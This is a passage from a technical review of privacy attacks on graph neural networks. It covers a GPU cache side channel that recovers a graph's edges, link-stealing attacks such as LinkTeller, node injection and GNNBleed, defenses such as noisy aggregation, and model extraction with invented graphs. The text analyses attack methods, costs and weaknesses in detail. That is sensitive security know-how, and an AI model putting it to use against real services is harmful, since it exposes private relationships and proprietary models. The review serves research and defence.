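| Computers | 35.8 | 26 | 30.8 / 98.5 | 86.6 / 96.8 | 33.2 / 99.2 | 87.2 / 98.6 |
| Photo | 31.1 | 25 | 46.6 / 98.5 | 93.8 / 97.2 | 48.3 / 99.3 | 94.9 / 98.6 |

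The paper's conclusion claims "over 90% accuracy" on all five datasets but doesn't define accuracy. Recall is above 90% on every dataset, both before and after the check, but precision on Computers reaches only 86.6% with CPU priming and 87.2% with GPU priming after the check. Before the check, precision is about a third. F1, which the paper doesn't report, would be above 90% on every graph after the check (91.4% on Computers with CPU priming).

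On Cora, the CPU-only attacker's edge list would contain about 4,970 of the 5,278 real edges and about 90 false ones. On Computers, it would contain about 238,000 real edges and 37,000 false ones.

### Why dense graphs are harder

An average query on Computers loads about 930 cache lines and touches roughly a fifth of the cache sets, compared with about 180 lines and less than 5% of the sets on Cora. The more sets a trace covers, the more likely an unrelated node's footprint is to fit inside it. Xu and colleagues attribute the low precision on Computers and Photo to this overlap.

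The chip assigns memory to sets by a regular formula, so some nodes may have nearly identical footprints. This is a likelier explanation for the false neighbours than crowding alone or noise. Pubmed has almost 20,000 nodes, which leaves more room for such lookalikes than Cora's 2,708. Crowding probably doesn't explain all the errors, because if lines fell into sets at random, a node with 26 lines would almost never fit by accident into a fifth of the sets. On Pubmed, an average query covers only about 2% of the sets, yet 17% of the reported neighbours are false before the check. Cleaner measurements hardly change that figure, so noise isn't the main cause either.

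Nodes with hundreds of neighbours may account for much of the rest. If the precision figures pool the answers for all nodes, and false candidates appear independently at the two ends of a pair, only about 3,000 false edges would pass the check on Computers. The actual number is about twelve times that. Pairs of these nodes could explain the excess, since each node's trace would be full enough for the other to appear falsely as a neighbour. The paper doesn't break down its errors by number of neighbours, so this is a guess.

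Recall is below 100% because the first filter can discard a real neighbour if the measurement misses a single line. The appendix's claim that this filter keeps every true neighbour holds only for a perfect trace. With CPU priming, 0.04% of sets have too low a count. A Citeseer node occupies about 118 lines, so it has roughly a 4.6% chance of losing at least one, and a Pubmed node with 18 lines has a 0.7% chance. That predicts recall of about 95.4% and 99.3%, close to the measured 94.2% and 99.1%. A longer feature list therefore increases the chance that the filter discards a node, even though it makes the node easier to recognise.

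### What the attacker must be able to do

The attacker needs to run a program on the same machine as the model. Attackers who infer edges from the model's answers can work from anywhere, so this is a much stronger requirement. But the program could presumably arrive as part of an ordinary application.

The attacker also needs to be able to choose which nodes to query. Xu and colleagues describe this as a common assumption, and it's reasonable for a service that lets customers look up any product or account. A service that lets customers ask only about themselves would expose just their own neighbours, whom they might already know.

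The attack must also repeat each query thousands of times in exactly the same way. For Cora, 4,000 runs for each of 2,708 nodes comes to nearly 11 million queries. Limiting queries would make this impractical, and a service that stored its answers would read the features only once for each node queried.

The profiling requirement is the hardest to assess. The attack needs a separate footprint for each node, but a query makes the GPU read all of a node's neighbours together. Xu and colleagues say that the attacker profiles each node individually by priming and probing the cache. They don't explain how an outside program would make the victim read only one chosen node. Querying a node with a single neighbour would isolate one footprint, but the attacker wouldn't know which node it belonged to, because the neighbour's identity is the secret.

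An attacker may be able to get around this. Feature lists probably sit one after another in memory, so locating a few might be enough to work out the rest. If the model also read the queried node's own features, every query would include one footprint from a known node. But Xu and colleagues describe neither approach. If they profiled the nodes by calling `index_select` on the victim's table themselves, the experiment gave the attacker an ability that the attacker in their threat model lacks. The code they released with the paper may show whether they did this.

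Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, reviewed 83 papers on hardware side channels from 2014 to 2024 and treated this kind of mismatch as a flaw. They argue that testing an attack with prerequisites that don't fit its threat model may measure the laboratory set-up instead of the attack. They found that 14 of the papers tested only in highly controlled or simplified conditions.

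Xu and colleagues also don't report edge recovery on a busy computer. Such omissions are common in the field, and Fayolle and colleagues found that 30 of the 81 papers for which the question was relevant didn't evaluate resistance to noise. They don't consider testing on one chip a flaw if the paper's claims concern only that chip. But Xu and colleagues' threat model refers to Apple's M-series in general, while all their measurements come from the M1. The prefetcher that Wang and colleagues found on the M4 could especially interfere with edge recovery, since it might load cache lines belonging to nodes that the query never touched.

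### How long it would take

Xu and colleagues give the time for one round of priming and probing but not for the whole attack. The estimates below multiply the number of nodes by the time for one node's repeated runs, which is 48 seconds with CPU priming or 5.7 seconds with GPU priming.

| Graph | Nodes | CPU priming | GPU priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 36 hours | 4 hours |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 44 hours | 5 hours |
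| Photo | 7,650 | 4.3 days | 12 hours |
| Computers | 13,752 | 7.6 days | 22 hours |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 11 days | 31 hours |

These figures are lower bounds because they leave out the model's own computing time, the runs used for subtraction, and the profiling. If profiling a node takes as many runs as querying it, every figure doubles. Xu and colleagues also allowed some slack in each round of their covert-channel test, bringing the round to 14 milliseconds with CPU priming and 8 with GPU priming. At that pace, the queries for Cora would take 42 hours with CPU priming and 6 with GPU priming.

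The footprints also have to stay valid throughout the attack. They depend on where the features sit in physical memory, so the attacker would probably have to profile every node again if the model restarted.

Once the profiles exist, an attacker interested in a single node could finish much sooner. Querying that node takes 48 seconds with CPU priming. Checking its edges from the other end means querying each candidate too. This adds about four minutes on Cora, where the average list has four or five candidates, and about an hour and a half on Computers, where it has more than a hundred.

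### Models that read more, or less, than the neighbours

The attack assumes that one query reads the features of all the queried node's immediate neighbours and nothing else. Many GNNs don't work this way. Xu and colleagues don't say how many layers their GCN has, and they report no tests with sampled neighbours or with several queries in one batch.

Depth is the most serious complication, because a model with two layers also uses the features of the neighbours' neighbours. *Scaling GNNs via Neighbor Sampling*, a tutorial for the PyTorch-based GNN library PyG, gives a small example. To make a prediction for node 0, the software selects its neighbours 2 and 3, then node 5 through node 2 and node 6 through node 3, and loads the features of all five nodes. An attacker who treated that trace as a list of 0's neighbours would wrongly report edges from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 6. The check from both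 ends wouldn't necessarily help, because if 5 is two steps from 0 in an undirected graph, 0 is also two steps from 5. On a graph like Computers, two layers could bring in more than a thousand nodes per query, making the trace far more crowded than any that Xu and colleagues describe.

The two-layer GCN for Cora in PyG's *Memory-Efficient Aggregations* computes predictions for all 2,708 nodes in one pass. If a service did this for every query, it would read the same features whichever node the customer named, and the trace would reveal nothing about that node's neighbours. The tutorial also replaces the gathering step with multiplication by a sparse adjacency matrix, which stores only the non-zero entries. The GPU would still have to read the features, so a version that handled one node at a time might still leak the node's neighbours, but it wouldn't use the function that Xu and colleagues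 attacked.

The order of multiplication also affects the cache trace. A GCN layer computes ÂHW and can multiply H by W before it combines the neighbours. In PyG's Cora example, the first layer turns each node's 1,433 features into 16 numbers, which fill half a cache line at four bytes each. If the model gathered these shorter lists, a neighbour would usually leave one line in the cache instead of 47, and two nodes would often share that line.

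Sampling changes the trace from run to run. PyG's loader picks at most a fixed number of neighbours for each node, so 4,000 repetitions of one query could read many different selections. If each selection included fewer than half of the neighbours, a cache set used by only one neighbour would average below 0.5 lines, and the attacker would round it to zero. An attacker could lower the cut-off, but would then find it harder to exclude noise.

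Batching hides which nodes are connected. By default, the loader merges the neighbours of all the nodes in a batch and removes duplicates. If a service batched the attacker's query with other customers' queries, the trace would contain the neighbours of every queried node. The other queries would probably change from run to run, so averaging the traces might remove some of their neighbours, but popular nodes would keep reappearing and could look like neighbours of the attacker's node.

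## Inferring edges from the model's answers

A remote customer can't watch the cache, but the model's answers also depend on the edges. The model averages some of the same numbers for two linked nodes, so their predictions tend to be similar. Some attacks compare predictions, while others alter part of the input and check which predictions change.

### Comparing two nodes' predictions

*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) named these attacks link stealing. In the simplest version, the attacker asks the model for the class probabilities of two nodes and reports an edge if they are close. The best of the eight distance measures tested in the paper was correlation distance, which compares the pattern of high and low values and ignores their overall size.

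The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen linked pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Against a two-layer GCN, the simplest attack reached 0.959 on Citeseer but only 0.635 on ENZYMES, a chemical dataset.

An attacker may also have the nodes' features, some of the edges, or a shadow dataset (another graph to practise the attack on). Each of the three may or may not be available, so there are eight attacks.

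| Attack | Features | Some edges | Shadow dataset | How the attacker decides | AUC, Citeseer | AUC, ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no | distance between predictions | 0.959 | 0.635 |
| 1 | no | no | yes | classifier trained on the shadow graph | 0.965 | 0.747 |
| 2 | yes | no | no | distance between features or predictions | 0.878 (features alone) | plotted only |
| 3 | no | yes | no | classifier trained on the known edges | 0.973 | 0.882 |
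| 4 | no | yes | yes | classifier trained on both graphs | 0.967 | 0.741 |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | as 1, with features | 0.969 | 0.685 |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | as 3, with features | 0.981 | 0.891 |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | as 4, with features | 0.977 | 0.698 |

Known edges help the most, but the attacker trains on half of all the edges in the graph, which is more than "some edges" suggests. Adding a shadow dataset makes the attack worse. The shadow and target graphs usually have different numbers of classes, so the classifier can't use the raw probabilities and has to rely on summaries that exist for both, such as distances. The scores with a shadow dataset are also higher than a real attacker should expect, because the table reports the best result from seven shadow graphs and the attacker wouldn't know which one to pick.

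The 0.878 for Attack 2 doesn't involve the victim model. Papers that cite each other tend to use the same words, so anyone with the features could rank the Citeseer pairs fairly well. The model leaks only the improvement from 0.878 to 0.959.

Despite an AUC of 0.959, the attack would also be imprecise on a whole graph, where unlinked pairs far outnumber linked ones. He and colleagues tested on equal numbers of each. When they split the Citeseer pairs into two clusters by distance and called the closer cluster edges, precision was 78.8% and recall 99.1%, which means that about 27% of the unlinked pairs were misclassified as edges. Citeseer has about 5.5 million pairs of nodes and fewer than 5,000 edges, so applying the same cut-off to the whole graph would produce nearly 1.5 million false edges, and precision would be about 0.3%.

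Many of those false edges probably join papers in the same class. This is consistent with a result for Pubmed, where the AUC was only 0.608 among pairs with almost identical predictions (a distance below 0.01). The attack is good at ruling out pairs with different predictions but much weaker at finding edges among pairs with similar predictions.

### Changing one node and watching another

LinkTeller, the attack that Wu, Long and colleagues (2021), in *LINKTELLER*, introduced, tests whether one node affects another. It assumes that one party, Alice, holds the edges and runs the GNN, while another, Bob, holds the node features and sends them to her for predictions. Bob can therefore change the features of any node he likes. He multiplies node u's features by 1 + Δ, where Δ is small, and measures how far node v's output moves:

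influence of u on v = ‖f(X′)ᵥ − f(X)ᵥ‖ / Δ

X is the original feature table, and X′ is the same table with u's features changed. f(X)ᵥ is the list of numbers the model returns for v, and the double bars denote the length of the difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

In the same four-node ring, with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1 and the same features and weights as before, setting Δ = 0.1 changes node 1's features from (3, 0) to (3.3, 0). In the one-layer model, node 2's output goes from (2, 0) to (2.1, 0), so the influence is 0.1/0.1 = 1. Node 4's output changes by the same amount. Node 3 doesn't average over node 1, so its output doesn't change, and Bob correctly identifies nodes 2 and 4 as node 1's only neighbours.

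With a second layer that averages each node's first-layer output with those of its neighbours, node 1's influence reaches node 3 through both node 2 and node 4. Node 3's output changes by (0.2, 0)/3. Node 2's output changes by only (0.1, −0.1)/3, because the layer averages node 2's own change with node 1's, which is in a different direction.

| Node | Steps from node 1 | Response, one layer | Response, two layers |
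|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The node that isn't a neighbour now responds the most. If Bob knew the graph had four edges and reported the four highest-scoring pairs, his list would include both pairs that have no edge. This happens because two routes of two steps each lead from node 1 to node 3. In a ring of five or more nodes, only one such route connects nodes two steps apart, and with plain averaging in both layers, the response is half that of a direct neighbour.

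Wu, Long and colleagues prove that in a GCN with k layers, two nodes more than k steps apart have no influence on each other. With one layer, any response therefore reveals an edge. With two layers, zero responses rule out most of the graph, but Bob still has to separate neighbours from neighbours' neighbours. They also argue that direct neighbours usually respond more, but this is an unproven observation about trained models.

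Bob therefore ranks all pairs by influence and decides how many to report by guessing the graph's density, the share of pairs that are linked. With 500 nodes there are 124,750 pairs, so if he believes 0.2% are linked, he reports the top 250 or so.

The main experiments used graphs of users of the streaming site Twitch, where edges are mutual friendships. Wu, Long and colleagues trained the GCN on the Spanish graph and attacked it on the graphs of other countries, sampling 500 nodes at a time. The table shows precision / recall in per cent.

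| Attacker's guess at the density | Russian graph | French graph |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter of the true value | 95.1 / 26.0 | 97.2 / 22.7 |
| half | 87.9 / 48.1 | 95.0 / 44.3 |
| correct | 71.8 / 78.5 | 84.1 / 78.2 |
| double | 43.5 / 95.0 | 51.3 / 95.3 |
| four times | 22.5 / 98.1 | 26.5 / 98.3 |

A wrong guess at the number of edges limits the result however good the ranking is, since an attacker who reports four times too many pairs can't get much above 25% precision. The ranking itself is good, since nearly every pair the attacker reports is an edge when the guess is four times too low.

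On the same samples, the similarity attack found almost no edges, with a precision of 0.0% on the Russian graph at every guess. Wu, Long and colleagues attribute this to the inductive setting, where the nodes are new to the model. That may be right, but the pairs tested also differed. Half of the pairs He and colleagues used were edges, whereas hardly any pairs among 500 sampled Twitch users are linked.

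LinkTeller needs about one query per node, so covering Cora would take roughly 2,700 queries. But each query includes the features of every node under study, so Bob has to know them.

*Black-Box Edge Privacy Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, by He, King and Huang, removes that last requirement with Maui, an attack that submits invented features. Maui gives every node the same random features, sets one node's features to zero, and records which predictions change. To weaken signals that arrive by indirect paths, it also blanks the features of nodes that influence both members of the pair being tested. Nodes that are closer together share more of these influencing nodes, so blanking them removes more interference for true neighbours.

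Maui addresses a flaw in LinkTeller's single ranking. Each neighbour has little influence on a node that has many, so that node's real edges can score lower than pairs two steps apart around a node with few neighbours. Maui rescales the scores before comparing them across the graph. It outperformed earlier attacks on two-layer GCNs, and its lead was larger for whole graphs than for single nodes. It still needs an estimate of the number of edges.

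### Adding nodes to the live graph

Some services let users add to the graph, for example by opening an account and befriending someone. *Node Injection Link Stealing Attack*, by Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues, exploits this to infer a target node's neighbours. The attacker records the model's predictions for a group of nodes, adds a new node with features of their choice, connects it to the target, and requests the predictions again. If a node's predicted probabilities change by more than a threshold, the attacker infers that it is a neighbour of the target.

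The attack's success depends heavily on the features given to the new node. Setting every feature to 1 gave an F1 of 0.99 on the French Twitch graph, 0.97 on the Russian one and 0.99 on Flickr, a graph of images. With every feature set to 0, the scores fell to 0.58, 0.48 and 0.71. LinkTeller scored 0.80, 0.74 and 0.32 on the same graphs. However, an account that claims every possible interest would be easy to spot, so the attacker has to balance effectiveness against the risk of detection.

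These scores overstate how well the attack would work in practice, because Zari and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept the one with the best F1. An attacker couldn't choose a threshold this way without already knowing the edges.

Song, Kabir and Mehnaz, in *GNNBleed* (2025), assume that the service shows users predictions only for their own nodes. This rules out the attacks described so far, which all need the prediction of at least one node in the targeted pair. Their attacker tests whether a target t and a candidate c are linked by adding three nodes:

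1. One new node is attached to t, and two to c. All three have the same features.
2. The attacker records the predictions for the new node at t and for one of the new nodes at c, called the anchor.
3. The attacker changes the features of the other new node at c by 10% and requests both predictions again.
4. The score is the change at t's new node divided by the change at the anchor.

The division corrects for differences between models. A graph attention network (GAT), for example, learns how much weight to give each neighbour, so a weak response may only mean that c gives little weight to the node that changed. The anchor is always two steps from that node, and its response shows how much of the change c passes on.

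Song and colleagues tested this on seven fixed graphs (Flickr, five Twitch graphs and LastFM, a social network of music listeners) and four types of GNN. For each of 100 target nodes, the candidates were all nodes within two steps. F1 was above 0.8 throughout and often above 0.9. LinkTeller, which was allowed to query the target nodes directly, also exceeded 0.8 on GCNs but fell to about 0.5 on GATs.

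For this comparison, every attack was given the true number of edges as its cut-off. The paper also tests a more realistic cut-off on LastFM, based on the scores of the 20% of the target's neighbours that the attacker already knows. With that cut-off, precision was between 94% and 99% and recall between 65% and 70%, which works out at an F1 of 0.78 to 0.82.

Real graphs change during an attack, and other users' activity also affects the predictions. A second version of the attack therefore compares only the direction of the two changes, not their size, over up to 15 queries. It reached an F1 of up to 0.8 on changing graphs, where earlier methods reached about 0.2. Precision was 63% and recall 67% for a GCN on LastFM with the realistic cut-off. F1 dropped to about 0.4 in the tests with the most changes to the edges near the target.

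### How depth decides which attack works

The attacks that alter the graph's features or nodes all make a change at one node and check whether the model's output changes at another. They differ in how many edges the effect has to cross. A GNN passes information across one edge per layer.

| Attack | Steps if the pair is linked | Steps if the pair is two apart | Layers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkTeller | 1 | 2 | mainly 2, also 3 |
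| Node injection | 2 | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| GNNBleed | 3 | 4 | mainly 4, also 3 |

The signal stops at the target's neighbours if the model has only enough layers to carry it that far. This probably explains much of the success of node injection. Its near-perfect scores come from two-layer GCNs, in which the new node's features reach the target's neighbours but go no further. With a third layer, its precision on the French Twitch graph fell from 99% to 85% and its recall from nearly 100% to 82%. LinkTeller's signal already travels past the neighbours in a two-layer model, and with a third layer its precision fell from 84% to 50% and its recall from 78% to 47%.

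The separation isn't perfect even at the ideal depth. Attaching a node to the target raises the target's neighbour count, and a GCN divides by that count, so the model's answers for nodes beyond the target's neighbours can change slightly. The same effect may be why a new node with all its features at 0 reveals anything.

A change to one node can't affect the model's output for another if the model has fewer layers than there are steps between them. In GNNBleed, the node that changes and the node that the attacker watches are at least three steps apart, so the attack should fail completely on a two-layer GCN. Two layers is the usual depth, and most of the other studies attacked models of that depth.

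### Why similar outputs can reveal edges

The similarity attack might work only because linked nodes already have similar features. *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) examines this by giving each node random features unrelated to its edges. The model is a linear GNN, which averages over neighbours without the σ step. The attacker sees each node's representation, the final list of numbers for that node, and reports an edge when two representations point in similar directions.

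Two long vectors of random features are almost always nearly perpendicular, so two nodes' representations are similar only if they average some of the same nodes. In a long ring with a one-layer network, neighbours share two of the three nodes they average, which gives a similarity of 2/3. Nodes two steps apart share one, which gives 1/3, and more distant nodes share none. The similarities therefore reveal the edges even though the features contain no information about them.

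The main theorem covers a graph with n nodes and a model with L layers, and makes three assumptions:

- Nodes have few neighbours, fewer than about log n on average (up to a constant).
- Each node has a very large number of features d, far more than (C log n)^(6L+2) · log n, where C is a constant.
- The weight matrix W doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others.

There is then a cut-off at which, with probability at least 1 − 2/n², the attacker finds every edge and wrongly reports at most a fraction (C log n)^(2L)/n of the unlinked pairs as edges. As the graph grows, this fraction goes to zero and the AUC goes to 1.

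Neither the conditions nor the conclusion transfers easily to practice. With C set to 1, a two-layer model on a million nodes would need more than 10¹⁷ features per node, a requirement that Wu, Fang and colleagues describe as a by-product of their proof. Because even a tiny share of the unlinked pairs can be a great many pairs, the theorem allows false edges to outnumber real ones by a factor of thousands on the same million nodes. It therefore guarantees a good ranking but little about precision. It also doesn't give the attacker a cut-off between linked and unlinked pairs.

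The experiments are more persuasive. They used eight real graphs and representations of 128 numbers, and the table gives AUC in per cent.

| Graph | Comparing features only | Attack on an untrained two-layer GCN | Attack on a trained two-layer GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 46.2 | 87.3 | 79.4 |
| Chameleon | 55.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 |
| Actor | 44.7 | 87.1 | 78.5 |
| Amazon Products | 52.0 | 99.6 | 94.5 |
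| Cora | 80.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Citeseer | 87.4 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Pubmed | 87.6 | 99.7 | 89.2 |
| Reddit | 95.9 | 97.3 | 95.1 |

In the top four graphs, the features reveal almost nothing about the edges, but the model's representations still reveal many edges. On Reddit, an attacker who has the features gains nothing from the trained model. Training made the attack less effective on every graph, perhaps because it leaves W more lopsided. These attackers see 128 numbers, which reveal more than the handful of class probabilities that customers of most services would see.

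### Graphs in which linked nodes differ

A graph is homophilic if its edges mostly join similar nodes, such as papers on the same subject, and heterophilic if they mostly join different ones, such as buyers and sellers. In *Beyond Homophily*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of graph across nine datasets from fields including politics, air traffic and chemistry. They considered attackers who see any combination of features, labels, predictions and the model's intermediate layers.

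How much information about the edges leaks depends on the combination of graph and GNN type. Labels are a poor guide to edges in heterophilic graphs, where a shared label doesn't suggest an edge. In GNNs designed for such graphs, the intermediate layers can reveal more about the edges than the predictions do, which gives an attacker who can read those layers an advantage over a customer who sees only the predictions. Averaging the similarity scores from several kinds of information often improved the attack little and sometimes made it worse.

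The attack by Zhou and colleagues searches for a complete adjacency matrix that would make the model produce the observed numbers at every available layer, rather than comparing nodes pair by pair. A variant for strongly heterophilic graphs favours edges between nodes with different predicted labels. The search adjusts the candidate matrix by following gradients through the GNN, so it seems to require a working copy of the model, including its weights. Zhou and colleagues report that the relative gains over earlier attacks are largest on heterophilic graphs.

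### Where similarity fails

Wu, Fang and colleagues also prove that the similarity attack has limits on dense graphs. They divide the nodes into K equal groups and link two nodes with probability p if they belong to the same group and q if they don't. The probability p stays fixed as the graph grows, so each node has edges to a constant fraction of its group. The features are again random and plentiful, and W leaves its input unchanged. Whatever cut-off the attacker fixes, with high probability at least one of these holds:

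- The attacker wrongly reports at least (1 − p)/2K of the unlinked pairs and misses at least q/2 of the edges.
- The attacker wrongly reports at least (1 − p)/2K + (1 − q)/2 of the unlinked pairs.
- The attacker misses at least p/2K + q/2 of the edges.

With three groups, p = 0.3 and q = 0.05, the values in the paper's experiments, the third condition amounts to missing 7.5% of the edges, which an attacker could tolerate. The bound matters because it doesn't shrink as the graph grows, and in the experiments the attack stalled across a wide range of model depths and feature counts. In a large dense group, every member's representation averages over so many of the same neighbours that all the representations look alike, whether or not two particular members are linked. The attacker still learns who belongs to which group, which may be sensitive in itself.

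"Dense" means something stronger here than it did for the cache attack. A product in the Computers graph has about 36 neighbours out of 13,752 nodes, which is enough to crowd a cache trace but is still sparse in this theory.

### What noisy aggregation guarantees

An owner can blur the representations by adding noise inside the model. In noisy aggregation, each layer scales its incoming lists of numbers to length 1, combines those of a node and its neighbours, and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number. Wu, Fang and colleagues prove that for any graph and any pair of nodes, the chance of reporting an edge that isn't there plus the chance of missing one that is must be at least

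1 − √(1 − exp(−C · Σ‖W‖² / σ²))

Here ‖W‖ is the most that a layer's weight matrix can lengthen a list of numbers, and the sum runs over the layers. C is 1 for a GCN and 4 for a GAT. Guessing gives a total of 1, so a bound close to 1 means that the attacker learns almost nothing. For a two-layer GCN in which both weight matrices have ‖W‖ = 1, the formula gives:

| Noise σ | Smallest possible total error |
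|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.66 |

With 128 numbers per node and σ = 1, the noise has a length of about 11, compared with roughly 1 for the signal. A GAT needs twice the σ for the same guarantee. Each further layer weakens the guarantee because it adds to the sum.

In practice, the similarity attack failed well before the theorem guaranteed it would. On Cora, with more than 1,024 numbers per node and no limit on the weights, its AUC fell below 0.6 while the model still labelled over 70% of nodes correctly. But unlimited weights can grow during training until the guarantee is worthless, so the result shows only that one simple attack failed, and a cleverer one might succeed. Wu, Fang and colleagues question whether the similarity attack is a reliable test of a model's privacy.

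### Why the scores can't be ranked

The similarity attack has an AUC of 0.959 on Citeseer in one study, an F1 of about 0.2 in another and a precision of 0% in a third. The studies differ in their graphs and models, and also in which node pairs the attacker had to classify and what help the attacker received.

| Study | Pairs tested | What sets the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | equal numbers of linked and random unlinked pairs | AUC needs none |
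| Wu, Long and colleagues (LinkTeller) | all pairs among 500 sampled nodes | a guess at the density, from a quarter of the true value to four times it |
| Zari and colleagues (node injection) | targets chosen at random | the value with the best F1 |
| Song and colleagues (GNNBleed) | 100 targets, each with all nodes within two steps | the true number of edges |
| Xu and colleagues (cache attack) | every pair in the graph | the traces themselves |

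Precision depends on how rare edges are among the pairs tested. AUC doesn't, but it does depend on how hard the unlinked pairs are to tell from linked ones. Song and colleagues point out that two randomly chosen nodes are usually too far apart to influence each other, so even a crude attack can tell they are unlinked. They use nodes two steps apart instead, because these are the hardest to tell from neighbours. An F1 of 0.8 on their pairs may be harder to achieve than an AUC of 0.95 on random ones, and neither can be compared with the cache attack's precision of 98.2% on Cora. Only comparisons within one study, on the same pairs and with the same kind of cut-off, show which attack is better.

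### Compared with reading memory

What can be compared across the studies is what each attacker has to see and do.

| Attack | What the attacker submits | What the attacker must see | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (Attack 0) | names of nodes | class probabilities for both nodes | a cut-off |
| LinkTeller | features of all nodes under study | the model's scores for those nodes | the real features, a density estimate |
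| Maui | invented features | class probabilities for those nodes | an estimate of the number of edges |
| Node injection | a new node attached to the target | probabilities for the possible neighbours, before and after | permission to add to the graph, a cut-off |
| GNNBleed | three new nodes and their edges | probabilities for the attacker's own nodes | permission to add to the graph, a cut-off |
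| Cache attack | names of nodes, thousands of times each | which cache sets the GPU has used | a program on the same machine, every node's footprint |

The cache attacker is the only one who doesn't need the model's answers. If a service returned only hard labels, the similarity attacker could see only whether two nodes had the same class, and a LinkTeller attacker would notice a change only when it altered a node's class. The cache trace would stay the same. Noisy aggregation wouldn't alter it either, because the GPU has to read the neighbours' features before it can add noise to their sum. The trace also shows roughly how many neighbours a node has, so the attacker doesn't need the density estimate that LinkTeller depends on.

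The side channel requires a program on the computer that runs the model and, for Cora with CPU priming, nearly 11 million runs, compared with about 2,700 queries for LinkTeller. A customer who can submit features and receives detailed scores may have little reason to use it. The side channel adds the most when a service accepts only the name of a node and returns only a label.

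## How a model is copied with invented graphs

To train a surrogate, an attacker first needs inputs to submit to the target model. These are hard to get because a GNN takes both features and edges as input, and both may be private. Early attacks on GNNs used real data for at least part of the input.

### Copying with real data

The seven attacks by Wu and colleagues differ mainly in what the attacker has to invent. In the attack that uses the most knowledge of the victim's graph, the attacker controls about a quarter of the nodes, perhaps by opening accounts, and knows their features and the edges around them. The attacker doesn't know the neighbours' features, so it invents them by averaging the features of nearby nodes it controls. An attacker with features but no edges uses a graph-learning method that picks the edges that best help a GNN classify the nodes. An attacker with edges but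 no features identifies each node with a list of zeros and a single 1, in a different position for each node.

The table shows fidelity in per cent against a two-layer GCN.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker makes up | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features and edges | neighbours' features | 89.6 | 84.8 | 89.0 |
| Features | edges | 82.5 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| Edges | all features | 80.9 | 60.2 | 72.8 |
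| Shadow graph | nothing | 79.0 | 71.4 | 81.8 |
| Shadow graph, features and edges | neighbours' features | 79.0 | 73.6 | 83.7 |
| Shadow graph and features | edges | 80.7 | 72.7 | 81.8 |
| Shadow graph and edges | features for the victim's graph | 79.1 | 73.1 | 81.3 |

The paper's abstract gives a fidelity of 84% to 89%, but only the attacker in the top row reaches that level on all three graphs. Edges alone were a poor substitute for features. On Citeseer, they gave 60.2%, less than the 63.2% from a plain neural network that ignored edges.

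The attacker who has only a shadow graph is a useful baseline. Shen, He and colleagues point out in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2022) that this attacker's surrogate trains without querying the victim. It learns from the shadow graph's own labels and still agrees with the victim on 71% to 82% of nodes. The attacker in the top row does only 7 to 13 percentage points better, and even this comparison is rough because the victims in the bottom four rows trained on only part of each graph.

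Shen and colleagues attacked inductive models. Their attacker holds 30% of the dataset's nodes, separate from the 20% used to train the victim, and may or may not know the edges among its own nodes. For each node, the victim returns class probabilities, an embedding (the list of numbers the model computes before classifying the node) or only a position on a two-dimensional plot. The two levels of knowledge and three kinds of output give six attacks. An attacker without the edges first links each node to the 24 most similar ones, then refines the links.

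On Pubmed, with the edges known, fidelity was 90% to 92% when the victim model returned class probabilities and 73% to 89% when it returned map positions. But Shen and colleagues also give the attacker the true labels of the nodes in the sample. An attacker with features, edges and true labels could train a reasonable model without querying the victim, so these figures don't show how much of the fidelity came from the theft.

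Wu and colleagues left the data-free case as an open problem, since the attacker would know nothing about the inputs behind the labels.

### Generating inputs that expose disagreement

Researchers attacking image models had already found a way around this. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) trains a second network, the generator, to turn random noise into images. The surrogate learns to agree with the victim on those images, while the generator learns to produce images on which the two disagree. The surrogate learns little from an image that both models already classify alike. As it improves, the models stop disagreeing on old images, and training pushes the generator towards new ones. *MAZE* (2020) describes a similar method.

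The approach adapts generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, produces fake data and another learns to tell it from real data. The real data in a GAN stays the same throughout training, but here the generator has to produce inputs that cause disagreement, and those inputs change as the surrogate learns.

This produced a copy with 88.1% accuracy after 20 million queries to a victim that recognised objects in small photographs with 95.5% accuracy. When Truong and colleagues queried the same victim with pictures of house numbers instead, the copy reached 66.6% at best. The choice of inputs mattered less for a victim that read house numbers, where random noise alone gave a copy with over 84% accuracy, compared with 95.2% from the trained generator. An untrained generator is therefore an important comparison for any attack of this kind.

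Graphs add a difficulty that images don't have, because an edge in an ordinary graph is either present or absent and can't be changed slightly. The usual training methods rely on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and use the effect on the loss to decide in which direction to change the input further.

### How StealGNN invents a graph

StealGNN, the attack by Zhuang and colleagues, builds each graph in two stages. A feature generator first turns a list of random numbers into a table with one row per node and as many columns as the victim expects features. The number of nodes is up to the attacker, and Zhuang and colleagues use 250. For a victim trained on Cora, each graph therefore has 250 × 1,433 = 358,250 feature values. The generator's last step squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1.

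The attacker then adds edges in one of three ways.

A graph with **only self-loops** joins each node only to itself. Â in the GCN formula then becomes the identity matrix and the layer reduces to σ(HW), so the victim classifies each node on its own features. In the earlier ring example, the victim would classify node 1 as red, the label it has without its neighbours.

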